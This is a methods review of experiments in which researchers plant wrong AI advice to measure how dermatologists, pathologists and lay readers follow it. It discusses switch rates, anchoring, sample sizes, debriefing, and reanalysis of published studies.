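A study needs several errors in each direction (false alarms and misses), on lesions of similar difficulty, and should report the two kinds separately. Unless errors are planted, a set of images can lack one kind altogether. The classifier in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* was right on all six clearly healthy images, so once the ambiguous images were removed, readers had no false alarm to accept.

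### How many errors

Too few errors make the estimate of harm imprecise. To estimate a switch rate $s$ to within $w$ on either side, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

$$n = s(1-s)\left(\frac{1.96}{w}\right)^2$$

cases in which the reader was right and the advice wrong. For a switch rate of 30% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 323 cases. If readers are right on 65% of the chosen images unaided, the researcher has to show wrong advice about 500 times.

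The formula assumes that cases are independent, but some readers follow wrong advice more readily than others, so ten answers from one reader contain less information than one answer from each of ten readers. The usual correction multiplies $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of usable cases per reader and $\rho$ is the correlation between one reader's answers. The table assumes a session of 30 images, and its last column uses an illustrative correlation of 0.2.

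| Planted errors per reader | Share of the 30 images | Readers needed if answers are independent | Readers needed with correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | About 250 | About 260 |
| 5 | 17% | About 100 | About 145 |
| 10 | 33% | About 50 | About 105 |

Increasing the errors from two to five cuts the number of readers needed by more than a hundred, but increasing them from five to ten cuts it by only about 40 more and doubles the share of wrong advice.

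Comparisons between groups require even more data. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who worked unaided, while the AI produced suggestions they did not see, made the AI's mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). The odds ratio was 2.08 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19), which is compatible with both no effect and a large harmful one. The unaided group's results suggest that many of the mistakes that looked like obedience to the AI would have happened anyway.

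But too many errors may lead readers to distrust the tool. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* describes a task in which participants tried to choose advantageous moves using AI advice that the researchers made worse partway through. Performance dropped sharply and then partly recovered, which suggests that participants adapted. Averaging over the whole session would understate how much the first errors hurt performance.

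But readers don't always become more cautious. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports earlier experiments with the tissue task, in which participants followed the wrong advice more often in the second half of the assisted phase than in the first. In one experiment, about 81% of participants said they had noticed errors, yet many still followed the wrong advice. About 17% of the advice was wrong in the main version of this task, and the error was fairly easy to see. A GP looking at an unfamiliar lesion is less likely to notice that the tool is wrong, so one error in five may not cause much distrust in a lesion study either.

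Most experiments with planted errors have used a similar rate, with 20% in Micocci and colleagues' study, 21% in Küper and colleagues' study and 24% in the mammography experiment that Sánchez describes. Micocci and colleagues also made all the remaining advice correct, so they knew the total error rate exactly, unlike the researchers in Vienna, whose network made additional mistakes. A researcher testing a tool that is wrong 5% of the time would have to show each reader 200 images to include ten errors. Recruiting many readers and showing each of them one or two errors is more practical.

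The position of the errors matters too, because an early mistake can make people distrust the AI from the start. The mammography researchers therefore began with ten correct suggestions, and Vicente and Matute kept wrong advice out of the first ten trials of their main task. Micocci and colleagues randomised the order, so about one GP in five would have met a wrong assessment on the first lesion. Starting with correct advice shows how readers respond to a tool they have come to trust, as in a clinic that has used a good classifier for months, but it probably also increases the measured harm.

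### The confidence shown with the wrong advice

The Vienna swap reused the network's own percentages, so wrong advice looked as confident as correct advice. Readers therefore couldn't use the percentages to spot wrong advice, which suits a study of confident mistakes. If wrong advice had lower percentages than correct advice, the experiment would instead test whether readers pay attention to the percentages. To find out how much confidence matters, researchers could show the same wrong diagnosis at 55% to some readers and at 90% to others.

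Advice given as a percentage also needs a clear meaning. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging, added an "AI interpretation" to each numerical risk, so the researchers could count a resident as following wrong advice if the answer matched the interpretation. A number alone can be ambiguous. In the first section's invented example, the altered advice gives 62% to benign keratosis and 10% to melanoma. A researcher would call that a missed cancer, but a GP who takes the 10% literally and applies the 3% threshold should still refer the patient. The researcher could not tell from the referral whether the GP had rejected the advice or followed it.

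### What readers are told about the tool

Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026), in *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, tested whether readers rely less on a tool they believe to be poor, using 83 GP residents and 50 clinical images of skin lesions. The residents first classified each lesion as malignant or benign unaided, then saw a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers described the tool as more accurate for one block of images and less accurate for the other. The suggestions were actually mock-ups and were equally accurate in both blocks.

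The description made no detectable difference to how much the residents relied on the advice (*P* = 0.319) or to their accuracy (*P* = 0.923). It did affect their confidence, which rose from 6.81 to 7.05 on a ten-point scale with the supposedly better tool but did not rise significantly with the supposedly worse one (6.89). Descriptions may still affect reliance, but this result doesn't show that a single sentence about accuracy is enough to adjust it.

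Schulz and colleagues also found that the odds of residents switching to the tool's answer were about twice as high when it was correct as when it was incorrect (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.22). For example, if residents accepted 25% of the wrong suggestions that contradicted them, they would have accepted about 40% of the correct ones. The researchers take this as a sign that residents had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Residents may also have switched because they doubted their first answers. With only two possible answers, correct advice can contradict a resident only if the resident's first answer was wrong, and people are often less sure of wrong answers.

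In the first of their 2026 experiments, Vicente and Matute tested different ways of describing the AI's accuracy to 175 students. Some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. Their error rates on the samples with wrong advice were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, but the evidence is weak because the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. The clearest difference was between the students who read about the 20% error rate and those who read nothing about accuracy, but it was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase.

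A general warning about AI bias and mistakes can help readers, but not reliably. In the second experiment, it lowered the error rate on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the rate was 35% without the warning and 32% with it, compared with 4% for people who had no AI advice.

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* describes a stronger intervention, in which radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both before reading 15 mammograms. Vicente and Matute cite it as evidence that encouraging a negative attitude to AI does not consistently stop people from accepting wrong advice.

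Readers may also respond to who they think is advising them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI as when it came from a person. The researchers revealed the source in some cases and concealed it in others, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of labeling the advice as AI or human. The AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. An experiment with planted errors can isolate that effect by attaching either label to the same wrong diagnosis.

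### Deception, lasting effects and debriefing

Researchers studying misplaced trust can't tell readers in advance which advice is wrong, but they can deceive them to different degrees. Micocci and colleagues presented their study as a simulation with fictitious patients, and the GPs knew that no real AI was involved. The researchers concealed only the wrong assessments, which they disclosed at the end. Schulz and colleagues went further and made false statements about the tool's accuracy, because their research question required it.

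A simulation is easier to justify when readers know it is one, but its results are harder to interpret. The GPs may have been less careful because no patient could come to harm, or less trusting because the tool didn't exist. Telling readers beforehand that some of the advice will be wrong would remove much of the deception, but the warning could also lower the measured harm. Because the wording of the consent form can affect the results, a study should publish it in full.

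The main ethical concern is that readers may keep making the planted errors after the study. Vicente and Matute tested for this in 2023 by switching off the AI after 60 samples and asking participants to continue alone. Participants misclassified 35% of the samples on which the AI was always wrong while it was on, and 18% after it was switched off. A group that never had advice misclassified 6% and 5% in the same two phases. Participants who had used the AI also tended to apply its mistaken rule to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Practising unaided first did not protect people, whose error rate rose from 7% alone to 37% with the AI, the same rate as people who started with the AI.

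Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 medical students. The error rate on the misleading samples was 35% with the AI and 26% after it was removed, compared with 1% in both phases for students who never had advice. The researchers gave no feedback on any answer and did not state the AI's accuracy, to avoid creating trust or distrust.

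These effects are large, but there are reasons to expect smaller ones in dermatology. The participants had learned the rule for the fictitious disease only minutes earlier, whereas a dermatologist has years of experience to weigh against a few bad suggestions. The AI also made the same mistake ten times, so participants could learn it as a rule, which they couldn't do with randomly chosen errors. The unaided phase followed straight after the assisted one, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. The main concern is for trainees, especially if a researcher repeatedly labels one type of melanoma as benign.

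The warning in the 2026 experiments may reduce the lasting effect of the wrong advice. In the third experiment, after the AI was turned off, warned participants misclassified 15% of the critical samples, unwarned participants 24%, and participants who had never had advice 6%. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning helped, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without advice. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, which weakens this argument.

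Lasting effects can also distort the measurements within a session. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a two-step study in which lay people estimated whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, with help from a model trained on too many dengue cases. Repeated contact with the model could influence people's estimates even before they saw its advice on a new case. In a lesion study, the same effect would make readers' later first answers less independent of the AI. The switch rate would then understate the harm, because some readers would already be wrong before the advice appeared. Researchers can check for this by placing the wrong advice at different points for different readers and comparing the accuracy of first answers before and after it.

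Micocci and colleagues emailed every GP after the study to explain its purpose and say that the diagnoses had not always been accurate. That corrects the deception, but GPs may still not know which lesions the tool got wrong. It would be safer to show readers those lesions again, with the correct diagnosis, the features that support it and their own two answers. This should happen as soon as each reader finishes, since someone who takes part in the evening may see patients the next morning.

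## Ordering the judgements and testing for anchoring

The two-step design lets researchers count the correct diagnoses that readers abandon after seeing the advice. But it may also change how readers treat the advice, because those who have already answered may want to defend their answer.

### The reader's own diagnosis and the AI's suggestion

Anchoring can mean two things in these experiments. A reader may stick to her own first diagnosis, or she may shift her judgement towards the AI's suggestion. If her first diagnosis is correct and the advice is wrong, the first kind of anchoring makes her less likely to switch to the wrong answer, while the second makes her more likely to.

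The dermatologist in the invented example switched from melanoma to benign keratosis despite her attachment to her first answer. The correct-to-wrong switch rate in a two-step design therefore measures how well readers resist wrong advice after they have committed to an answer.

A two-step study, in which readers diagnose each lesion before and after seeing the AI's advice, doesn't measure how they would have answered if they had seen the advice with the image. A reader who saw "benign keratosis, 62%" when she opened the image might never consider melanoma, and the data would show no switch because she had given no earlier answer. Testing for anchoring on the AI requires a group of readers who see the advice from the start. If committing to an answer first does protect readers, two-step studies underestimate the harm in a clinic whose software shows its output together with the image.

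### Radiologists who answered first agreed less with the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw a real AI tool's estimates together with the image. The other group recorded provisional judgements, then clicked a button to reveal the estimates and could revise their answers.

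The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. They also rated the advice less useful. Answering first didn't make them slower.

So committing first made these readers more resistant to advice in general without making them better at spotting bad advice. The group that saw the AI's estimates at once was only marginally more accurate than the group that committed first. It agreed with the AI more, which should have given it a clear advantage because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but it also followed more of the AI's errors.

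The effect might be smaller on clear-cut skin lesions, because Fogliato and colleagues favoured X-rays on which experts had disagreed. Anchoring on the AI was also minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, which may be the better comparison for melanoma. The radiologists may also have left their answers unchanged partly to save effort, since revising meant going back through a form with 33 findings, whereas a dermatologist who has given one diagnosis can change it with one click.

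Earlier experiments with lay people gave mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people who answered before seeing the advice relied less on it when it was wrong, one that found no anchoring effect, and one in which answering first improved accuracy only marginally.

### The two orders tested on skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison using clinical images of skin. In one study, 623 lay people judged whether lesions were melanomas or nevi. In the other, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students named up to three possible diagnoses for each of a wider range of skin conditions.

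The wrong advice came from the classifier's own errors, but the researchers controlled how many each person saw. They sampled the images so that every lay person saw 10 correct predictions and 2 wrong ones. Physicians and students also saw 12 images each, with an expected 2.5 wrong predictions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two orders. In the human-first order, participants diagnosed each image unaided and then again with the AI's advice. In the AI-first order, they diagnosed it with the advice and then again after the advice had disappeared.

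Participants were also randomly assigned one of four kinds of output. Some saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V had to justify whatever diagnosis the classifier made. When the classifier mistook an unusual nevus for a melanoma, for example, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the lesion did not match.

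The table shows how the advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points. These figures compare unaided and aided answers, so they appear to come from the human-first order.

| What accompanied the prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

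Written reasons made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice was significantly wider with written reasons than with confidence alone (*P* = 0.035). The loss from wrong advice did not differ significantly between the two conditions (*P* = 0.108).

Physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and they report that medical students relied on the AI more. But the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. Unaided, their first-choice diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases. If that rate also held for the images the AI got wrong, the number of times a physician who would have been right met wrong advice was about

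$$153 \times 2.5 \times 0.115 \approx 44$$

Splitting the cases between two orders and four kinds of output leaves five or six per combination. The physicians rarely knew the right answer, so the study can't show that they resist wrong advice when they do know it.

### Did seeing the AI first do more harm?

According to the abstract, showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The main text gives weaker evidence, because it doesn't report accuracy by order for only the images the AI got wrong, which is the comparison needed to test this claim. Across all images, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the orders for lay people (*P* = 0.650) or physicians (*P* = 0.572). This doesn't rule out anchoring, since most of the advice was right, and people who followed it more closely would have gained on the images the AI got right what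 they lost on the others.

Besides order, the groups differed in whether they could see the advice when they gave their final answers. It was still on the screen for the human-first group but had been removed for the AI-first group. Removing it may have weakened its influence and hidden part of the anchoring effect.

The evidence for anchoring comes mainly from the share of "deferential" participants, those whose final answers were wrong on every image the AI got wrong. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average in the AI-first order, but the difference was not significant for any kind of output. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, when the AI's output included written reasons. The 153 physicians were split across eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so 19 points corresponds to three or four people.

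This measure also confuses deference with not knowing the answer. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time and never sees any advice would still be wrong on all of 2.5 images with a probability of about

$$(1 - 0.115)^{2.5} \approx 0.74$$

About three quarters of physicians would therefore count as deferential even if none of them deferred. For lay people, who were right 69.7% of the time unaided, the figure is about 9%, so the measure works better for them. The researchers also found that participants classed as deferential were less accurate unaided, but this follows partly from the definition, because people who know more are more likely to get at least one of those images right.

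*Nature Medicine* published the final article on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same figures as the preprint for lay people with written reasons, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%. It also quotes Xu as saying that written reasons shown first produced particularly strong deference among physicians. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe for MIT News, also reports that people became more deferential when they saw the AI first. Neither account gives a number for the effect of order. Seeing the AI first plausibly increases deference, but the preprint's figures are too weak to establish this for physicians.

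### Other doctors' diagnoses have a similar pull

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) found clearer evidence of anchoring in a randomised trial without AI. The trial recruited 149 dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from biopsies under the microscope. Each classified 18 biopsies of pigment-cell growths on a five-class scale from benign to invasive melanoma, then the same 18 again at least a year later.

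In the second round, participants saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of the biopsies. It was always a real diagnosis, either more or less severe than the participant's own first one. For the other biopsies, participants learned that no earlier diagnosis was available.

This control condition is the most useful part of the design because people change some of their diagnoses over a year anyway. Elmore and colleagues compared the changes with and without a colleague's diagnosis. Participants were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class after seeing a more severe diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe class after seeing a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). For example, if 20% of diagnoses had become more severe without a colleague's diagnosis, a ratio of 1.52 would mean that about 30% did so after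 a more severe one.

Colleagues' diagnoses also led participants to change correct answers. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports a ratio of 1.96 for moves to a more severe class when the participant's first diagnosis was correct and 1.46 when it was wrong. The higher ratio does not necessarily mean that correct diagnoses are easier to overturn, because the confidence intervals overlap and correct diagnoses were probably more stable in the control condition, so the same absolute increase would produce a larger ratio.

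Similar trends appeared among dermatopathologists who had earlier said that prior diagnoses did not influence them at all. Readers' own reports of whether the advice swayed them therefore can't replace measuring its effect.

Participants saw the colleague's diagnosis together with the biopsy, at least a year after giving their own, which they had probably forgotten. The trial is therefore closer to an AI-first experiment than to a two-step one. It shows that a person's advice can have this effect too, but not whether a machine's advice has a stronger effect. Elmore, quoted by UCLA Health, recommends that doctors giving second opinions not see the first opinion if the goal is independence.

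### Measuring anchoring separately from automation bias

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tried to measure automation bias and anchoring separately in one experiment. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with the same images and a real AI system's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half of the images in each round.

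To count automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for genetic testing. They counted a case when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but the AI's estimate and the expert's aided estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. The 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the share of correct estimates that became wrong after wrong advice must be higher than 7%.

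Anchoring is a matter of degree, so it needs a different measure. If $I$ is the expert's first estimate, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the final one, the weight of advice is

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

An expert who first says 20%, sees 40% from the AI and ends at 30% has moved halfway, so $w$ is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues estimated average weights with a regression that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate. The first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44, which they interpret as moderate anchoring.

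Averaging two independent, equally good estimates is sensible and gives each a weight of 0.5, so a weight of 0.44 isn't in itself evidence of bias. Anchoring becomes harmful when people give bad advice too much weight. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own and 0.74 when it was closer, so they appeared to discount bad advice without ignoring it.

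The design has a more basic problem, because no group made the second estimate without AI. The AI's estimate contains information about the tissue, so it would help to predict the expert's second estimate even if the expert never saw it. Suppose that the expert's errors are independent between sessions, and that the expert's errors, the AI's errors and the true percentages have standard deviations $\sigma_I$, $\sigma_A$ and $\tau$. In a simple model with normally distributed values, the AI's apparent weight without any influence at all is

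$$\frac{1/\sigma_A^2}{1/\sigma_I^2 + 1/\sigma_A^2 + 1/\tau^2}$$

This comes to 0.42, close to the reported 0.44, if we use invented but reasonable values of 15 percentage points for both kinds of error and 25 for the spread of true percentages. The real figure without any influence from the AI is probably lower, because an expert who misjudges an image once is likely to misjudge it the same way again. The AI may well have influenced these experts, but the regression can't show by how much.

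The researchers also used a single reliance score as a proxy for both biases:

$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

The score ignores the direction of a change. An expert who moves from 20% to 10% after the AI suggests 40% has moved away from the advice, but the formula gives a reliance of 0.25. The score also doesn't distinguish between following good advice and following bad advice.

In the experiment, time pressure raised the mean reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54 (*P* = 0.017), but the count of automation bias was 19 out of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. Time pressure may still have affected automation bias, because the counts are small and the estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure. Even so, the reliance score is a poor proxy for automation bias and at best a rough measure of anchoring.

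A skin lesion study could measure weight of advice and switch rate more cleanly by asking readers for a probability of malignancy as well as a diagnosis. Researchers could then calculate the weight of advice from the change in probability and the switch rate from changes in diagnosis. They should calculate the weight of advice separately for images with wrong advice.

### The comparison groups a study needs

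To separate the effects of advice, order and reconsideration, researchers need three groups of readers, assigned at random and working on the same images.

| Group | What readers do | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Diagnose unaided, see the advice, give a final diagnosis | Counting correct diagnoses abandoned after wrong advice |
| Second look | Diagnose unaided, look again without advice, give a final diagnosis | Counting correct diagnoses abandoned anyway |
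| Advice first | See the image and the advice together, give one diagnosis | Measuring accuracy when the advice can shape the first impression |

Suppose each group gives 100 answers on the images assigned wrong advice, and readers are right on 65 of them unaided. In the answer-first group, readers abandon 20 of the 65 correct diagnoses after seeing the advice and correct none of their errors, so 45 final answers are right. In the second-look group, readers look again without advice and abandon 4 of the 65. The switch rates are 31% and 6%, so the advice accounts for about 25 percentage points of the answer-first group's rate.

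If only 35 out of 100 answers are right in the advice-first group, wrong advice has reduced the number of correct answers by 30, compared with 20 in the answer-first group. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the advice has therefore prevented 10 errors per 100 answers. We can't know which readers in the advice-first group would have been right unaided, so we can measure a difference in accuracy for this group but not a switch rate.

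The second look should match the advice step as closely as possible, with the same pause, the same invitation to reconsider and the same freedom to change the answer. If the unaided and aided readings are weeks apart, as in the study by Rosbach and colleagues, the study instead needs an unaided repeat after the same interval, as in the trial by Elmore and colleagues.

Comparing the two orders takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 35% accuracy at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

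$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.45 \times 0.55 + 0.35 \times 0.65)}{0.10^2} \approx 372$$

answers on wrong advice in each group. With five planted errors per reader, that means about 75 readers per group, and more once the calculation allows for the similarity between one reader's answers. The physicians in the study by Xu and colleagues gave only about 190 such answers per order.

### What committing to a first answer protects against

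Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The recommendation is reasonable, but committing first doesn't fully protect people from wrong advice. Lay people who did so still lost 15 to 21 percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Committing to a diagnosis first can also preserve mistakes. If a reader starts with "nevus" and keeps that diagnosis when the AI correctly suggests melanoma, resisting the advice harms the patient. Committing first also doesn't protect against false confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a clinician who is wrong. The clinician then has no reason to look again and may become more confident in the error. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the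 AI, which is when a colleague could help most.

The protection presumably depends on how seriously readers take the first answer. In a busy clinic, a doctor who must enter a diagnosis to unlock the AI's output may enter the first plausible one. Readers in an experiment may also put off thinking hard until the second step if they know that advice is coming. Their first answers would then understate what they can do alone, and the study would miss correct diagnoses that they might otherwise have made and then abandoned after seeing the advice. Researchers can check for this by comparing the first answers with those of readers who expect no advice.

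## Counting the harm: switch rates and other measures, worked on one data set

A two-step study shows whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were each right in every case. Researchers can combine these three facts into several measures of harm, and the same data can look alarming on one measure and reassuring on another. The experiment by Küper and colleagues is a good example to work through because they planted the errors and published a count for every combination of the three.

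### Twenty-four lesions and a slider

Most of the 223 dermatologists responded to a single email sent to members of the Professional Association of German Dermatologists. They took part online in the summer of 2023, without payment, and had an average of 15.5 years of experience. They judged the 24 lesions on a slider from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and the AI's advice appeared on a scale next to it.

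The researchers placed the advice at a random position 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so it always looked fairly confident. For 5 of the 24 lesions, they put it near the wrong end. They told participants that the AI was 80% accurate, close to the actual 79% (19 of 24). After the last lesion, each participant saw a summary showing which advice had been wrong.

Küper and colleagues don't state whether the images were dermoscopic, or whether the same five lesions had wrong advice for everyone. They randomised the order of right and wrong advice for each participant, but that doesn't show whether the wrong advice was always on the same lesions. The counts give a fairly good answer to that question.

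### The eight combinations

The 223 dermatologists made 5,352 judgements, which fall into eight groups.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Kept a right answer that the advice supported |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Abandoned a right answer that the advice supported |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Resisted wrong advice |
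| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Abandoned a right answer after wrong advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Corrected an error after right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Kept an error in spite of right advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Corrected an error in spite of wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Stayed wrong with wrong advice |

The correct-to-wrong switch rate uses only the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong:

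$$\frac{82}{82 + 487} = \frac{82}{569} \approx 14.4\%$$

Relative self-reliance is the rest of the same 569 cases, 487 out of 569 or 85.6%. Relative AI reliance covers the opposite situation, in which the dermatologist was wrong and the advice right:

$$\frac{139}{139 + 1{,}245} = \frac{139}{1{,}384} \approx 10.0\%$$

The 82 abandoned answers are 1.5% of all judgements, 7.4% of the judgements with wrong advice, and 14.4% of the judgements with wrong advice in which the reader's initial answer was right. Only the last percentage is a switch rate.

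Mean accuracy rose by only 1.0 percentage point, from 63.9% to 64.9%. Dermatologists corrected 142 wrong answers and abandoned 88 right ones, a net gain of 54 correct answers in 5,352. Küper and colleagues report an enormous effect size for this gain, a Cohen's *d* of 4.5. This is probably a mistake, because 4.5 percentage points is also the standard deviation they give for the change, and their test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.2.

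Ignoring correct advice led to 1,245 wrong final answers, and following wrong advice led to 82. When the advice contradicted a dermatologist, it was right 71% of the time, but the dermatologist switched to it in only 11% of those cases. Always copying the AI would have given an accuracy of 79%. The 82 cases still matter, because some may have been malignant lesions that a dermatologist had recognised and then called benign. The published counts don't show how many, because they don't separate missed cancers from false alarms.

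### Where the slider counts as right

Küper and colleagues used cut-offs to turn slider positions into right and wrong answers. They counted 61 to 100 as right for a malignant lesion and 1 to 40 as right for a benign one. They counted 41 to 60 as wrong for every lesion, because people tend to leave the slider near the middle when they are unsure. Some of the 1,930 "wrong" first answers therefore came from dermatologists who were undecided.

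This rule treats gains and losses differently. Suppose a dermatologist sets the slider to 70, sees advice at 20 and moves to 55. If the lesion is malignant, the researchers count this as abandoning a correct answer. If the lesion is benign, she has moved the same distance towards the truth, but they count no correction because 55 is still wrong. With a single cut-off at 50, they would have counted neither move.

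A switch rate of 14.4% and a relative AI reliance of 10.0% therefore don't establish that dermatologists followed wrong advice more readily than right advice. Part of the difference may come from the unequal distances. The undecided answers have the opposite effect, since someone at 50 needs to move the slider only slightly to end up right. The combined effect is hard to guess, but anyone with the individual slider positions can recalculate both rates with other cut-offs, and a study of this kind should publish the results for at least two cut-offs.

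### What weight of advice adds

Weight of advice is how far a reader moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the reader's first answer and the advice. It can be calculated without cut-offs. The table gives four invented responses to a melanoma for which the wrong advice is 20.

| First answer | Final answer | Weight of advice | Result under the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65 | 0.36 | Right both times |
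| 62 | 60 | 0.05 | Abandoned a right answer |
| 30 | 20 | 1.00 | Wrong both times |
| 10 | 5 | −0.50 | Wrong both times |

The first reader began almost certain of cancer and ended in some doubt. Under the switch rate, she counts as having resisted the advice, although a doctor at 65 may wait where a doctor at 90 would operate. The second reader's confidence barely changed, but it happened to cross the cutoff, so it counts as a switch. The third became more confident in a mistake because the AI agreed with him, but he is left out of the switch rate because his first answer was already wrong.

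The fourth response shows a weakness in the measure. This reader was already surer than the AI that the lesion was benign, and she became surer still, perhaps because the AI agreed. Her weight is negative, as if she had rejected the advice. The formula can also give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice, which here is 20. A move from 22 to 10 gives a weight of 6, and a first answer of exactly 20 leaves the weight undefined because the denominator is zero.

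Researchers cut off extreme values at different points. Küper and colleagues limited the weight to between −1 and 1. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* uses limits of −5 and 5, so that the measure can capture people who end up more confident than the advice. Averages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. Küper and colleagues report that dermatologists gave right advice significantly more weight than wrong advice, but both averages round to 0.1. Perhaps most of them moved a tenth of the way towards the advice each time, or perhaps they ignored it nine times out of ten and adopted it completely on the tenth. The earlier study suggests a pattern closer to the second, since its dermatologists moved the slider noticeably in only about 30% of cases. Vodrahalli and colleagues propose a two-stage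 model in which people first decide whether to use the advice and then how much weight to give it. A study can report both the share of cases in which readers moved and the average weight when they did.

It should also separate advice that contradicted the reader's first answer from advice that agreed with it. Correct advice agreed with the dermatologists' first answers more often than wrong advice did, so the comparison by Küper and colleagues mixes the effect of correctness with the effect of agreement.

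### A random draw produced harder cases

Küper and colleagues chose the five lesions for wrong advice at random, "without regard to difficulty", in order to avoid bias. The counts show that the draw was unlucky. Before any advice appeared, dermatologists were right on

$$\frac{82 + 487}{1{,}115} = 51.0\%$$

of the altered cases, but on

$$\frac{2{,}847 + 6}{4{,}237} = 67.3\%$$

of the others. The advice can't explain this gap, because these are the first answers.

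The 16-point gap in how often first answers were right also suggests that every dermatologist had the same five altered lesions, or nearly the same. If the researchers had drawn a separate five for each dermatologist, the 1,115 altered cases would have been spread fairly evenly over all 24 images, and first answers would have been right about equally often in both groups. Chance alone would then rarely produce a gap of more than 3 or 4 points.

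With one draw of five for everyone, such a gap is unremarkable. In the lay tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, the standard deviation of unaided accuracy from one item to another ranged from 17 to 29 percentage points. If it was 20 points for the 24 lesions, the standard deviation of the gap between five random lesions and the remaining 19 is about

$$20 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{19}} \approx 10$$

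points, so a gap of 16 or more in one direction or the other would occur in about one study in ten. Random selection balances difficulty over many studies. It can't be relied on to do so within one study that has five altered cases.

Because the altered cases were harder, there were fewer right first answers that wrong advice could overturn. If dermatologists had been right on 67.3% of the altered cases, there would have been about 750 usable cases instead of 569. People who are right on a hard case are also often less sure of their answer, so they may be more likely to switch. Küper and colleagues found that participants with high confidence in their first answers were more likely to keep them when the advice was wrong. The 14.4% may therefore be higher than it would have been on typical lesions from the same set. Küper and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the random choice may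 have influenced the results, and they recommend controlling for difficulty.

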